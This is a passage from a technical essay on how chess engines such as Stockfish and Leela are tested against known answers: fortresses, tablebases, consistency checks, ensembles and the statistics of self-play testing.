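The experiment with twelve fortresses included no won positions for comparison, so it shows that scores level off in fortresses but not how often they also level off in wins. A rule that labeled every position a fortress would also have been right on all twelve. Guid's averages don't show how often scores level off in wins either, because an average can rise while many individual scores stay flat.

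The missing rate, which is how often the score is flat in won positions, matters a great deal because fortresses are rare. Suppose an engine rates one side as far ahead in 10,000 positions, of which 100 are fortresses and the rest are wins. If the score is flat in every fortress and in 5 per cent of the wins, it will be flat in 595 positions, and only about one in six of these will be a fortress.

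Guid and Bratko's paper contains a false alarm, although they don't present it as one. Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated engine of 2006, scored every won position with king and rook against king at 4.92 at any search depth from 4 upwards, unless it found the checkmate. Because the score didn't change with depth and many moves shared it, their method would misclassify one of the simplest wins in chess as a fortress.

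An engine's score can stay flat in a won position because of a fault in the engine. Guid and Bratko had Rybka play out 100 positions in which mate takes 16 moves, against a tablebase defence. Searching to depth 10, where its scores were flat, Rybka failed to win 19 of them within fifty moves, and its wins took 32 moves on average. At depth 2, where its scores varied, it won all 100. A flat score therefore shows that the engine cannot find progress. There may be none to find, or the engine's evaluation may not reward it.

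A flat score is also harder to interpret with Leela, because its predicted result cannot go above +1. A score of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, so one would expect a flat score near the top of the scale even in an easy win.

Scores can also stay flat when there is a difficult win. In another position from Dvoretsky's manual, White seems unable to get past Black's barrier, but can win by advancing a pawn from g3 to g4 and giving up two of the last three white pawns. Rybka's scores for its preferred moves stay flat up to depth 20, and with normal settings it doesn't recommend the pawn move even at depth 30.

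Guid and Bratko then set Rybka to calculate an exact score for every legal move, which alpha-beta search normally avoids. The pawn move's score started low but rose between depths 2 and 10, and from depth 17 the move was Rybka's first choice. They recommend this slower analysis whenever the main score levels off. On their computer it reached depth 12 in less than ten seconds, so checking a flat score for a hidden breakthrough takes little time even if there is none.

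In the forum discussion *Endgame fortress handling*, Tsvetkov proposed a stricter rule based on moves played instead of search depth. A program would declare a draw in a late endgame if its lead was more than three pawns and had not grown by more than half a pawn in ten moves. He excluded middlegames, where a pawn break might be too deep for the search to find. He then listed positions that he thought the rule would correctly call draws, but later noticed that in one of them, with a queen against two knights, the queen could probably break into the fortress. The rule did not reveal the error, and he had no independent answer key to check the list against, so he missed it at first.

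A participant in zamar's discussion suggested having Stockfish play out a suspected fortress against itself to see whether the score approaches a draw. This would help detect many real fortresses, but Rybka's 19 failures show that an engine can draw a won position by playing it badly.

H. G. Muller had a different objection to Tsvetkov's rule. He argued that search tricks cannot replace knowledge in the evaluation, which could recognise such fortresses without any search, from features such as locked pawns or a trapped king. Stockfish's developers have had little reason to adopt either approach. According to *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong essay, several methods for detecting fortresses exist, but the gain in playing strength has not been worth the extra complexity. A method that adds too little strength to justify its complexity could still be useful to someone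 analysing a position.

### Different scores for equivalent positions

Sometimes the rules of chess guarantee that two positions have the same true value. If an engine gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used this idea to test Leela in four ways:

- **Mirrored boards.** They swapped the two sides' positions and the player to move. Whatever was true for White should now be true for Black.
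- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the true value.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing Leela's own choice should leave its evaluation roughly the same. If it doesn't, either an evaluation was wrong or the move was a mistake.
- **Rotated and reflected boards.** Without pawns or castling, the direction of the board makes no difference.

The first three tests used 400,000 middlegame positions from a database of master games. The last test needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random, each with eight pieces. Leela ran 400 simulations per position. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount. Leela's scores range from −1 to +1, and a draw and a win are 1 apart.

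| Test | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored boards | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Rotated and reflected boards | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

Large differences are rare, but 0.03 per cent of 400,000 positions is still about 120. In one of them, from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero because White had a mating attack. The check exposed this serious mistake without a tablebase or a stronger engine.

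Leela's low failure rate for mirrored boards comes largely from its design, so it is weak evidence that the engine's scores are right. Leela's network, like others of the AlphaZero type, receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image give it almost the same input.

More search makes Leela more consistent, but only gradually. When the number of simulations increased from 400 to 3,200, the share of recommended moves that changed the score by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5 to 6.5 per cent, and the share that changed it by more than 0.25 fell from 0.2 to 0.03 per cent.

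The rates also depend on how one looks for failures. Fluri and colleagues searched for boards that Leela scored differently after a half-turn, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines the positions with the largest differences. With 1,600 simulations, the scores differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05 per cent of random positions, and the genetic algorithm raised this to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. A deliberate search can therefore find failures more often than the rate on ordinary positions suggests.

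### What inconsistency reveals about Stockfish

An earlier study reported many inconsistencies of this kind in Stockfish. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced its results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* but questioned their meaning. The original tests searched only to depth 10 and included many random positions and checkmate problems. On positions from real games searched to depth 20, differences were much less common, and for one type of reflection, almost none exceeded 0.3 pawns.

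In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 rated one side 0.66 pawns ahead at search depth 20, but 2.17 pawns ahead when the researchers mirrored the board. The two scores roughly agreed at depths 19 and 21, and at every depth from 25 to 30. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the inconsistencies always disappeared if Stockfish searched for long enough.

Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, which affects the shortcuts the search takes. At depth 10, forcing Stockfish to use equivalent orders for both boards removed more than 95 per cent of the differences in random positions and about 64 per cent in positions from real games. At depth 20, it removed no more than a tenth of the differences but reduced about half of them to less than 0.4.

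They call this behaviour "not a bug, but a feature", because correcting it would slow Stockfish down without making it stronger. That seems right for a developer, but one of the two scores would still have misled a player who stopped at depth 20 in the Carlsen position. The inconsistency was a useful warning that the search had not settled, although it did not reveal a blind spot.

### Consistent and wrong

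An engine that scored every position as 0.00 would pass all four of the tests used on Leela but would be useless. A perfect evaluation must be consistent, but consistency is only weak evidence of how accurate an imperfect one is.

Stockfish 15.1 provides a less artificial example. Fluri and colleagues compared its neural network with its older, hand-written evaluation. When both versions searched the same number of positions per move, the network version won a large majority of their games. Yet the two did about equally well on one consistency test. The recommended move changed the score by more than 0.5 in 1.1 per cent of cases with the network and 1.2 per cent with the hand-written evaluation. The hand-written version did much worse on rotated boards. When it searched enough extra positions to match the network version's strength, its rate of these score changes after recommended moves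 fell to 0.2 per cent, about a fifth of the network version's rate.

An engine can pass these tests and still misjudge a fortress, because its error is systematic. If it misjudges a Penrose position, it will probably misjudge the mirror image by the same amount. Playing a forced or recommended move doesn't reveal the error either, since the new position has the same barrier and gets the same wrong score.

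The two warning signs therefore partly conflict. Guid and Bratko treat an unchanged score as a warning, while the recommended-move test treats it as a success. A won position can fail that test slightly because its score rises as White makes progress, and a misjudged fortress can pass it perfectly. Checking for inconsistent scores is better for finding isolated slips and unfinished searches than for finding the blind spots that fortresses have exposed.

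### Disagreement between players

Another player may have a different blind spot, but comparing two engines' scores directly can be misleading because engines use different scales. Guid gives a position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca that ten programs, all searching to depth 12, scored from −0.35 to +0.20. He also found that Rybka's scores generally stayed closer to zero than Crafty's, and that the same score corresponded to different results in practice. A one-pawn gap between two engines' scores may therefore reflect their different scales as much as a difference in how they assess the position.

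Zahavy and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one network, with an extra input that selects the player. One player trains only to win. The others also receive a reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, which falls to zero once they differ enough. Together the ten play as many training games as an ordinary AlphaZero. With 400 simulations, they chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position across 3,233 opening positions.

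Every player searches the puzzle position separately, and a rule then selects one player's answer without access to the solution. The researchers tried four rules, which use the averages (Q) and exploration bonuses (U) from each player's search.

| Rule | Selected player |
|---|---|
| Visit | The one whose search gave a single move the most simulations |
| Value | The one whose best move has the highest average |
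| Lower confidence bound | The one with the highest Q − U, which counts against moves that few simulations have tried |
| Gap | The one with the lowest value among those close to the highest |

The highest of ten estimates is likely to be an overestimate, and the Gap rule guards against this. In a fortress with the attacker to move, for example, the Value rule selects the player that overrates the attack most.

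The researchers compared these selections with an ideal result, in which a puzzle counts as solved if any of the ten players solves it. This requires the answer key, so it is only an upper limit on what a selection rule could achieve. The table gives their results for the Gap rule with 100 million simulations per position, in percentage points. The middle column compares the selected player with the one trained only to win. The last column shows how much more the team would have scored if the rule had selected a successful player whenever there was one. (The paper describes this comparison unclearly, but only this reading is compatible with its other results.)

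| Puzzle set | Gain from selecting a player | Further gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|
| STS, about 1,000 multiple-choice puzzles | 0.39 | 2.63 |
| Challenge set | 0 | 11.1 |
| Penrose set | −0.61 | 4.41 |
| Hard Talkchess, about 200 puzzles | 9.16 | 15.79 |
| Lichess, about 500 puzzles | 1.67 | 2.52 |

Selecting a player helped considerably on the Hard Talkchess puzzles, but in almost 16 per cent of them the rule chose a player that got the puzzle wrong when another got it right. Selection didn't help on the Penrose set. Some players judged two of the hardest Penrose positions correctly without having trained on them, but the team had no reliable way to tell which players to trust.

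Some of these extra solutions may be luck, since ten attempts are more likely to include a right answer than one. Zahavy and colleagues checked this on the Lichess puzzles, using a less thoroughly trained team. They compared the team with the player trained only to win, which got one attempt per team member, each with different random choices. The diverse team solved more puzzles at every team size and search length they tried, so the number of attempts does not fully explain its advantage.

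The researchers were trying to solve puzzles and did not measure how well disagreement works as a warning, but their results give a partial answer. Whenever the selected player was wrong and a teammate was right, the two must have disagreed, so a warning based on disagreement would have caught all of those errors. It would also have given a false alarm whenever the selected player was right and a teammate was wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. If all ten players made the same misjudgment, there would have been no warning.

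The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson ran into a similar problem when he tested versions of Leela on fortresses in 2021. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the results improved when he considered several of Leela's top moves instead of only the first and guided it through the stages of a position. As with the AlphaZero team, a good move was sometimes among the candidates but was not the first choice.

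Selection worked better when the researchers could use game results. They matched each of the ten players against an ordinary AlphaZero many times from each of 74 openings. For each opening, they selected the player with the best results in the other games from that position. This made the team 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero. The player trained only to win was 30 points stronger, and perfect selection would have made the team 60 points stronger. Selecting by past results therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible gain from choosing among the players. On the puzzles, where the rule could use only the players' own searches, it achieved at most 40 per cent.

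## What happens when developers use the known answers to improve the engine

Developers can use known answers to improve an engine as well as test it. They can use tablebases to correct its training data, or change the program after it misjudges a fortress. A user can also load tablebases for the engine to consult during a game. Each of these improvements changes what a later test on the same positions measures.

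### Looking up answers during play

Stockfish can use tablebases even when the board has too many pieces for them, because its search looks up the smaller endgames it reaches. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page in Stockfish's documentation, explains that a score near 200 pawns means the engine has found a line that leads to a winning tablebase position.

Leela's first tablebase support, in 2018, made some of its endgames worse. Version 0.17 could look up whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but only immediately after a capture or a pawn move, and it could not read the DTZ distances that show how to make progress. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* explains how this caused problems. With seven pieces on the board, Leela might estimate its chance of winning at 99 per cent. A six-piece position that the tables listed as won counted as 100 per cent, so Leela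 would give away material to reach one. It then had to win the new endgame by itself, which was sometimes much harder. According to the developers, it was not rare for Leela to draw or lose games that would have gone better without tables.

Giving away the material keeps the win, so a tablebase test would not count it as a mistake. The trouble came from comparing the 99 per cent, which estimated how Leela's own game would end, with the 100 per cent, which assumed perfect play. Leela could not play the endgame perfectly. The developers had already written code to read DTZ but had not tested it in time for the next engine tournament.

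Stockfish still has trouble finishing some won games. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260524-1220*, wrote in May that it often plays trivial endgames badly at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) and fails to find a forced mate. He proposed that it play the move that leads to the shortest mate whenever it can.

Tablebases now add very little to Stockfish's strength. Stockfish's *Useful data* lists the gain from six-piece tables for ten versions of the engine, each with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

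| Stockfish version | Gain from six-piece tables (rating points) |
|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | 14.5 to 16.5 |
| 12 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 11.1 |
| 14 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 2.7 |

The drop at version 12 coincides with the introduction of the neural network.

Uski (2025), in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, posted a newer result from the Stockfish wiki. Version 17.1 played 50,000 games against itself, with six-piece tables on one side only. The result is given as −1.26 rating points because it refers to the side without tables. The side with tables won 13,853 games and lost 13,671, a net gain of about one win per 275 games. The margin of error is 1.46 points, so the true gain from the tables could be zero or nearly three points.

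These were full games, with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, from openings in which one side was already about a pawn ahead. Joerg Oster, replying to Uski, wondered whether the lopsided openings affected the result, and pointed out that such a match mainly tests the win-draw-loss tables, not the DTZ ones. Reading the tables also takes time. In Uski's tests, which started from endgames, the tables made the engine weaker until the computer had loaded them into memory. De Man, who designed the Syzygy format, suspects this slowdown is now very small.

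A gain of one point therefore doesn't mean that Stockfish plays endgames almost perfectly. It could make many mistakes in positions that rarely occur, or that arise only after the game is decided. Its opponent was the same engine, which may have failed to exploit those mistakes.

If an engine has tables loaded, testing it on the same tables checks little more than whether the program reads the files correctly. That check is still useful, because the Stockfish contributor guide *Creating my first test* notes that the project's usual test games hardly exercise the tablebase code. To test the engine's own judgment, a tester has to unload the tables or choose positions just outside them. The eight-piece tables that Lichess published are suitable because an engine with seven-piece tables still has to choose its own moves until the first capture.

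### Training on corrected results

Leela's value network learns from the results of self-play games, and some of those results are misleading because the program plays some training moves at random and makes mistakes on others. If White reaches a won endgame but only draws the game, the network learns to treat the earlier positions as draws.

In 2018 the developers began an experiment to correct such results with tablebases. killrducky (2018), in *TB Rescoring*, describes the procedure:

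1. Volunteers' computers play the training games without tablebases and send them to a server.
2. The server looks for a capture or pawn move that leaves at most five pieces, with neither side able to castle.
3. It looks up that position and gives its true value to all the positions that led up to it.
4. It continues to the next such move and relabels the positions in between.

Only the positions that the server looks up are certain to receive the right label. A position from forty moves earlier gets the same label, which may be wrong if a player made a mistake in between. Still, the method removes the errors that come after the lookup, and the volunteers don't need to store any tables.

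A year later the developers used larger tables. Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training* (2019) describes a network that received extra training with seven-piece rescoring and won TCEC's fifteenth season. The developers could not tell whether it was stronger than the latest network from the main run. They have therefore used tablebases to correct results in at least some of Leela's training runs, but these posts are too old to show whether they still do this.

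A network trained on correct results doesn't necessarily learn how to finish a game. In the forum discussion *Leela endgame training?*, a user complained that a network from the 2018 experiment played aimlessly with only three pieces left. Another user blamed the rescoring and wrote that these networks shuffle their pieces until shortly before the fifty-move limit and then win. Eric Bonneau asked whether a network that learns early which endgames are won might lose its knowledge of the final steps. Rescoring is a plausible explanation, but nobody in the discussion compared two networks that differed only in that respect.

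Dietrich Kappe, who took part in the same discussion, had trained a network called Ender only on endgames, using six-piece tablebases. The change that most improved its evaluations was starting a tenth of the training games with a random half-move clock between 0 and 99. Scores for drawn endgames fell from about 2.5 to about 0.2. Zahavy and colleagues later varied the clock in the same way when they trained AlphaZero on fortresses.

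After such training, a tablebase test measures how well the network learned from the tables as well as what it discovered through self-play. This affects the conclusion that Leela approaches perfect play with longer training. If the 2021 network that Haque and colleagues tested was trained on games with tablebase-corrected results, its low error rate is weaker evidence of what self-play can achieve alone.

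The test still has some value, because developers could not have trained a network on more than a small part of the larger tables. Even a trillion different training positions would cover less than a quarter of one per cent of the seven-piece set. But the four-piece endgames in Haque's test contain only 20.6 million positions, so developers could have trained a network on a large share of them.

### Leela's scores as Stockfish's answers

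Leela's developers publish their training data under an open licence. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had started to use it. By version 18, Stockfish's developers were training it on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela.

A tablebase replaces a doubtful result with the true value, whereas Leela's rescoring of the training positions for version 19 replaces it with Leela's own estimate, which may be wrong. But if tablebases have made Leela's endgame evaluations more accurate, Stockfish can benefit from them even if its developers use no tablebases in training.

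Stockfish won't reproduce Leela's scores exactly, because its network is much smaller and its search works differently. A tablebase can still reveal the errors they share.

### Why rare errors are repaired late

A change to Stockfish normally has to pass two rounds of games between the old and new versions, which the developers run on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. The first round gives each side ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and the second gives six times as much. The maintainers can still reject a change that passes, and they expect a big benefit from any change that makes the program much more complicated.

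Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the number of games in a test depends on the results. As they come in, the software compares two hypotheses, for example that a patch adds nothing and that it adds two points on a rating scale adjusted for draws. The test stops when the logarithm of their likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 or −2.94, which means that the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Developers use a looser test for patches that simplify the program, which can pass without making the engine stronger.

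Two older patches dealt specifically with fortresses. At the time, Stockfish had both a neural network, known as NNUE, and a faster hand-written evaluation, which it used when one side was far ahead in material. The first patch, Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses*, made Stockfish switch to the network more often as the fifty-move count rose. The second, Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker*, made it switch sooner, and the accompanying note describes the hand-written evaluation as "just bad" in some fortresses.

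The table gives the results for the patched version. The gains in rating points follow from the Elo formula.

| Patch and test | Games | Wins | Losses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use NNUE more, short | 51,824 | 5,836 | 5,653 | 1.2 |
| Use NNUE more, long | 29,768 | 1,747 | 1,590 | 1.8 |
| Detect quicker, short | 47,872 | 3,908 | 3,720 | 1.4 |
| Detect quicker, long | 73,616 | 2,326 | 2,143 | 0.9 |
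| Detect quicker, long (repeat) | 18,264 | 642 | 532 | 2.1 |

In the first row, the patched version won 183 more games than it lost. It scored 50.18 per cent, a lead of 1.2 Elo points with a margin of error of about 1.4. The true gains may also be smaller than those in the table, because a test that stops as soon as a patch passes tends to stop on a lucky run.

The figures also don't measure how many fortresses Stockfish learned to judge correctly. The second patch was meant to save time by making the engine search fortresses less and critical lines more. Some of the gain may therefore have come from positions without a fortress.

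A repair that matters less often is very hard to detect. One that saves half a point in one game out of a thousand is worth 0.35 rating points. With the spread of results in the first row, developers would need about 900,000 games before the gain was twice its standard error. If the repair saves half a point in one game out of ten thousand, they would need about 90 million.

The repair must also improve play enough to make up for the time it takes. *Useful data* estimates that one per cent of speed is worth 2.1 Elo points in short games and 1.4 in long ones. A fortress check that slowed Stockfish by one per cent would therefore have to save half a point in about one short game in 165 to offset the lost speed. If the developers only wanted to win games, they would be right to reject most such checks.

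Stalemate was a similar case. Like most alpha-beta engines, Stockfish ended each line with a short extra search that didn't check for stalemate, presumably because checking so many positions would be slow. pb00067 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232*, improved stalemate detection in this search in April 2025, after version 17.1. Xu (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250824-1750*, simplified the code four months later after a test of 107,392 ordinary games. The test showed no loss of playing strength, but it could easily have missed a small rise in overlooked stalemates.

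### Correction history and Stockfish 18

According to its release announcement, Stockfish 18 can "evaluate fortresses significantly better than previous versions" because of improvements in the search, including correction history.

Correction history adjusts the network's evaluation during the search. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* describes the first version, based on an idea from the Caissa engine. Whenever Stockfish searches a position, it compares the result with the network's original score. It records the difference under the position's pawn structure, giving deeper searches more weight. When it next reaches a position with the same pawn structure, it moves the network's score in the direction of the earlier results.

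This could help in a fortress, where the pawns usually can't move. Suppose the network evaluates a position at +3.00 for White, but a few lines reach the fifty-move limit and return 0.00. Stockfish can then lower its evaluation of every position with the same pawns, including ones it hasn't searched. But the search has to find some lower scores first, and the correction can be wrong if White can break through in another position with those pawns. The first version could also change a score by only 32 of the engine's internal units, well under half a pawn.

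In September 2024, Shawn Xu reduced the dependence on pawns by having Stockfish also keep records for the placement of kings with queens and rooks, of kings with bishops and knights, and of each side's pieces without its pawns (Xu, *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, 2024). In December 2025, the developers let the parts of the engine that search in parallel share their corrections (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042*, 2025).

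The first correction history gained between one and two rating points in self-play, and Xu's additions gained about four in short games and nine in long ones. These figures cover all kinds of positions. The notes on the two patches don't include fortress test results, and the announcement has no figure for its claim about fortresses. Running versions 17 and 18 on the Penrose set would show whether the claim holds there.

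### The network that Stockfish 19 dropped

Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the hand-written evaluation, but it added a similar shortcut, a second, smaller network that quickly evaluated "easily decided" positions. The engine used this network whenever the difference in material exceeded a threshold. This rule works well for most lopsided positions but badly for fortresses.

In May 2026 the developers removed the small network. *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (anematode, 2026) mentions a fortress from one of the test games that Stockfish seemed to misjudge because every position in it went to the small network. But the main argument for the removal was that the second network made the program harder to maintain.

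The removal failed two self-play tests, even with the looser limits for simplifications. The version with one network won 8,492 short games and lost 8,795, which put it about three rating points behind. In a much slower test of 386,998 games, it was only half a point behind. The maintainers accepted the change anyway, so the self-play rule leaves some room for judgment.

Removing the small network had made Stockfish about 2.5 per cent slower on anematode's computer. That slowdown alone should weaken the engine by about five points in short games, according to the estimate in *Useful data*. The measured loss was smaller, which supports anematode's view that the small network's poorer evaluations had been weakening the engine somewhat. Stockfish's announcement of version 19 also says the engine is now stronger in positions where the small network had underperformed.

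### Repairing a position or a whole class

A tablebase lookup corrects only the positions in the table. Removing the small network affects many more positions, because all lopsided positions now go to the main network, but it removes only one cause of error. In Blass's fortress, the difference between a rook and three pawns may have been too small to trigger the small network. If so, the main network produced the wrong score, and removing the small network would not have corrected it.

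The two older patches also show how a repaired fault can return. They limited the use of a fast evaluation in fortresses, but a later version introduced another fast evaluation with much the same weakness. Checking a fixed collection of lopsided fortresses before every release might have revealed this earlier. The check would have to compare the engine's scores with the true values. Self-play from these positions would not be enough, because if both versions hold the draw, every game ends the same way, however badly they misjudge the position.

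Such a collection helps catch old faults when they return, but once developers have trained an engine on it, a good score no longer shows that the engine can judge similar positions. To test that, the tester has to keep some positions out of the training, preferably a whole kind of position, because AlphaZero scored 88 per cent on randomly chosen unseen positions but 12 per cent on an unfamiliar kind of blockade.

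A tester can draw a fresh sample of tablebase positions for every new version of an engine. Fortresses with many pawns are much scarcer. Any developer can train on the published Penrose set, so a tester who wants to be sure the engine hasn't trained on the test positions has to compose new fortresses and prove that they hold.

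## What known answers can tell us about positions without them

The test results seem to support two opposite conclusions about the rest of chess, but each depends on an assumption that the tests can't establish. Leela makes mistakes in four-piece endgames, so it presumably makes them in more complicated positions too. On the other hand, it makes so few that one might reasonably trust it everywhere.

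### From known mistakes to unknown ones

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. The engine makes mistakes in positions whose true value we know.
2. Whatever causes those mistakes is also present in positions whose true value we don't know.
3. Therefore the engine makes mistakes there too.

The conclusion as it stands is almost certainly true, but we hardly need the tests to show it. Stockfish loses some pairs of games from the same opening, which already shows that it makes mistakes somewhere. People usually want a stronger conclusion, either that the engine errs about as often in positions without known answers or that it makes the same kind of error there.

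An error rate measured in one small endgame doesn't even apply to another. With 400 simulations, Leela made no mistakes in 2.4 million positions with rook against rook, but 423 in 4.7 million with pawn against pawn. A tester also can't simply extend the trend to more pieces. Haque (2021) gives average error rates of 0.0034 per cent with four pieces and 0.0857 per cent with five, about 25 times as high. If each further piece multiplied the rate by 25, it would be 2 per cent with six pieces, 54 per cent with seven and more than 100 per cent with eight.

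Knowing the cause of an error makes it easier to predict whether engines will also make it in positions without known answers. Engines misjudge fortresses because their evaluation favours the side with more material in every position the search can reach. This cause doesn't depend on the number of pieces, so the same error should occur in crowded positions. Stockfish's game against Leela in April 2025 fits this prediction.

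### From correct moves to trust

The optimistic argument needs more premises:

1. The engine chose correct moves in all or nearly all of the positions tested.
2. The test was large enough to reveal mistakes if the engine made them at a rate that matters.
3. The remaining positions are no harder for this engine than the tested ones.
4. Therefore we can trust the engine's moves in the remaining positions.

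The engine must also not have learned the test answers in training, since otherwise its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles new positions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* notes that one counterexample proves a model can't be trusted to always be right, but proving that none exist is usually hard.

A game program can play much less accurately than its reputation suggests. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) describes how researchers completely solved awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits, in 2002. They used the solution to check two top programs, Marvin and Softwari, which people had assumed were almost perfect. Marvin had played a correct move in only 82 per cent of cases and Softwari in 87 per cent.

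### Are checkable positions easier or harder?

Positions with few pieces should be easier because the search has fewer moves to consider and reaches the end of the game sooner. But they may be rare in self-play, which would make them harder for the network. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied a game in which these two effects oppose each other.

The researchers trained AlphaZero agents of various sizes on Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. They ranked positions by how often they occurred in self-play. Frequency was roughly inversely proportional to rank, so the thousandth most common position occurred very roughly a thousandth as often as the most common one. They then used a solver to find the true values and measured the squared difference between these and the value network's predictions.

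The network's errors grew as positions became rarer, even though rare positions were easier to calculate. Most of them came late in the game, and an ordinary alpha-beta program could solve them exponentially faster than the common ones. The network was most accurate in the positions that were hardest to calculate, because it had seen them most often.

Chess may not follow this pattern. Müller, in his talk on the work of Haque and colleagues, describes chess as a "converging game", which gets simpler as pieces disappear, whereas Connect Four games spread out into more and more different positions. Checkers and Oware, a close relative of awari, also converge, and Neumann and Gros found that some of their late positions were among the most common. In these games, the largest networks evaluated late positions better than smaller networks did, but they evaluated the more important early positions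 worse, and their playing strength fell. If the same happened in chess, an engine could improve on a tablebase test while getting worse at middlegames.

Rarity and difficulty are also hard to separate in the chess results. The five-piece endgame has about 122 million legal positions, compared with fewer than 25,000 in the king and rook against king test. Each five-piece position is therefore likely to be rarer in training as well as harder to calculate, and either could explain why Leela makes more mistakes in that endgame.

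Neumann and Gros measured the value network's misjudgments, not the moves an agent plays after searching, and search makes a large difference. In the four-piece endgames, the policy network alone made more mistakes at rare decision depths, but this pattern disappeared after 400 search simulations. Inexperience therefore matters less in these endgames than in fortresses, where search can't correct for it.

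Ordinary middlegames differ from both tablebase endgames and fortresses. The search can't reach the end of the game, but the network has trained on a vast number of similar positions. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences, so an endgame error rate could overestimate or underestimate the rate in middlegames.

The tested program also differed from the tournament version. Haque switched off a shortcut that makes Leela's search more efficient and ran the search on a single processor thread, so that results would be repeatable. Haque and colleagues add that tournament versions used stronger networks, which Leela's developers trained on games played by networks like the one tested. The published error rates are therefore probably too high for a tournament engine in the same endgames.

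### How many positions to check

With 400 simulations, Leela made 46 mistakes in the 1,579,833 positions tested with queen against rook. Suppose a tester had checked only 10,000 of these positions, chosen at random. The expected number of mistakes would be

10,000 × 46 / 1,579,833 ≈ 0.29,

and the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 46 / 1,579,833)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.29) ≈ 0.75.

At Leela's actual mistake rate, about three out of four tests of 10,000 random positions would find nothing wrong. As a rule of thumb, if n random trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 positions this limit is 0.03 per cent, about ten times Leela's actual rate. A tester would need about 100,000 positions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake.

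A tester can find mistakes much more efficiently by searching drawn positions, since about 25 of the 46 mistakes occurred in the roughly 85,000 positions that are drawn.

| Positions tested | Expected mistakes | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the whole endgame | 0.29 | 75% |
| 10,000 from the draws | 2.9 | 5% |
| All 1,579,833 | 46 | 0% |

The tester wouldn't need to know in advance that the draws were difficult. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2 per cent of draws and 0.15 per cent of wins. If the tester ran the network alone on 10,000 random positions, it would make about 25 mistakes, about 11 of them in the roughly 540 draws. That would be enough to suggest concentrating the slower tests with search on draws. However, the trial would miss the unusual positions in which the network's first choice is right and the search replaces it with a mistake.

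Searches that target error-prone positions exaggerate the overall error rate. The error rate in drawn positions is ten times the rate in the whole endgame, so a tester has to weight each class of position by its size before combining the results. The same applies to automated searches, such as the genetic algorithm used to look for inconsistent evaluations in Leela.

Random sampling estimates the rate of mistakes well when they are frequent enough. The one-per-cent sample of queen and rook against queen contained about 230 mistakes even with 1,600 simulations. But random sampling could easily miss a small blind spot. If an engine failed in a class of 100 related positions, a one-per-cent sample would contain one of them on average, which would look like an isolated mistake, and 37 per cent of the time it would contain none.

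Checking every position avoids these problems, but only for the endgame and settings tested. It also gives positions that no sensible game would reach the same weight as common ones. Estimating how often an engine errs in practice therefore requires a sample from real games, although a developer looking for blind spots needs the strange positions too.

### A stronger computer or a weaker human with a proof

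Tablebases and fortress proofs both supply reliable answers, but for different reasons. A tablebase is reliable because it plays better than the engine. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* contrasts engines, which find strong moves in any position but without a guarantee, with tablebases, which play perfectly in a small subset of positions. The human who proves that a fortress holds is a much weaker player than the engine and may be unable to find a good move in most other positions. The proof is still reliable because checking it requires much less skill than playing well.

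The two methods therefore reveal different errors. An exhaustive computation covers every position in its range, including wins that no human understands, but it requires exact rules and a manageable number of positions. A short proof can cover positions with many more pieces, but only where the reason for the result is simple. If an engine misjudges a middlegame because of a manoeuvre that takes 200 moves and has no simple explanation, neither method is likely to reveal the error.

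A human without a proof is much less reliable. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* gives an example from Go on a 7×7 board, which people had been trying to solve since at least the 1990s. Wu, who created the Go engine KataGo, ran a long analysis of the board with it. KataGo confirmed many of the human lines but found a surprising move that seems to gain Black one point more than people had thought possible.

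Wu doesn't regard this as a solution either. He describes KataGo's 7×7 analysis as a probably mostly accurate guess, and says that rigorous proofs exist only for boards of about 5×5. *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo* compares a version of KataGo with a line of optimal play on the 5×5 board. The engine's choices mostly match that line, but at one point it rates other moves 1.5 points above the correct one. A similar error on the 7×7 board could easily go unnoticed.

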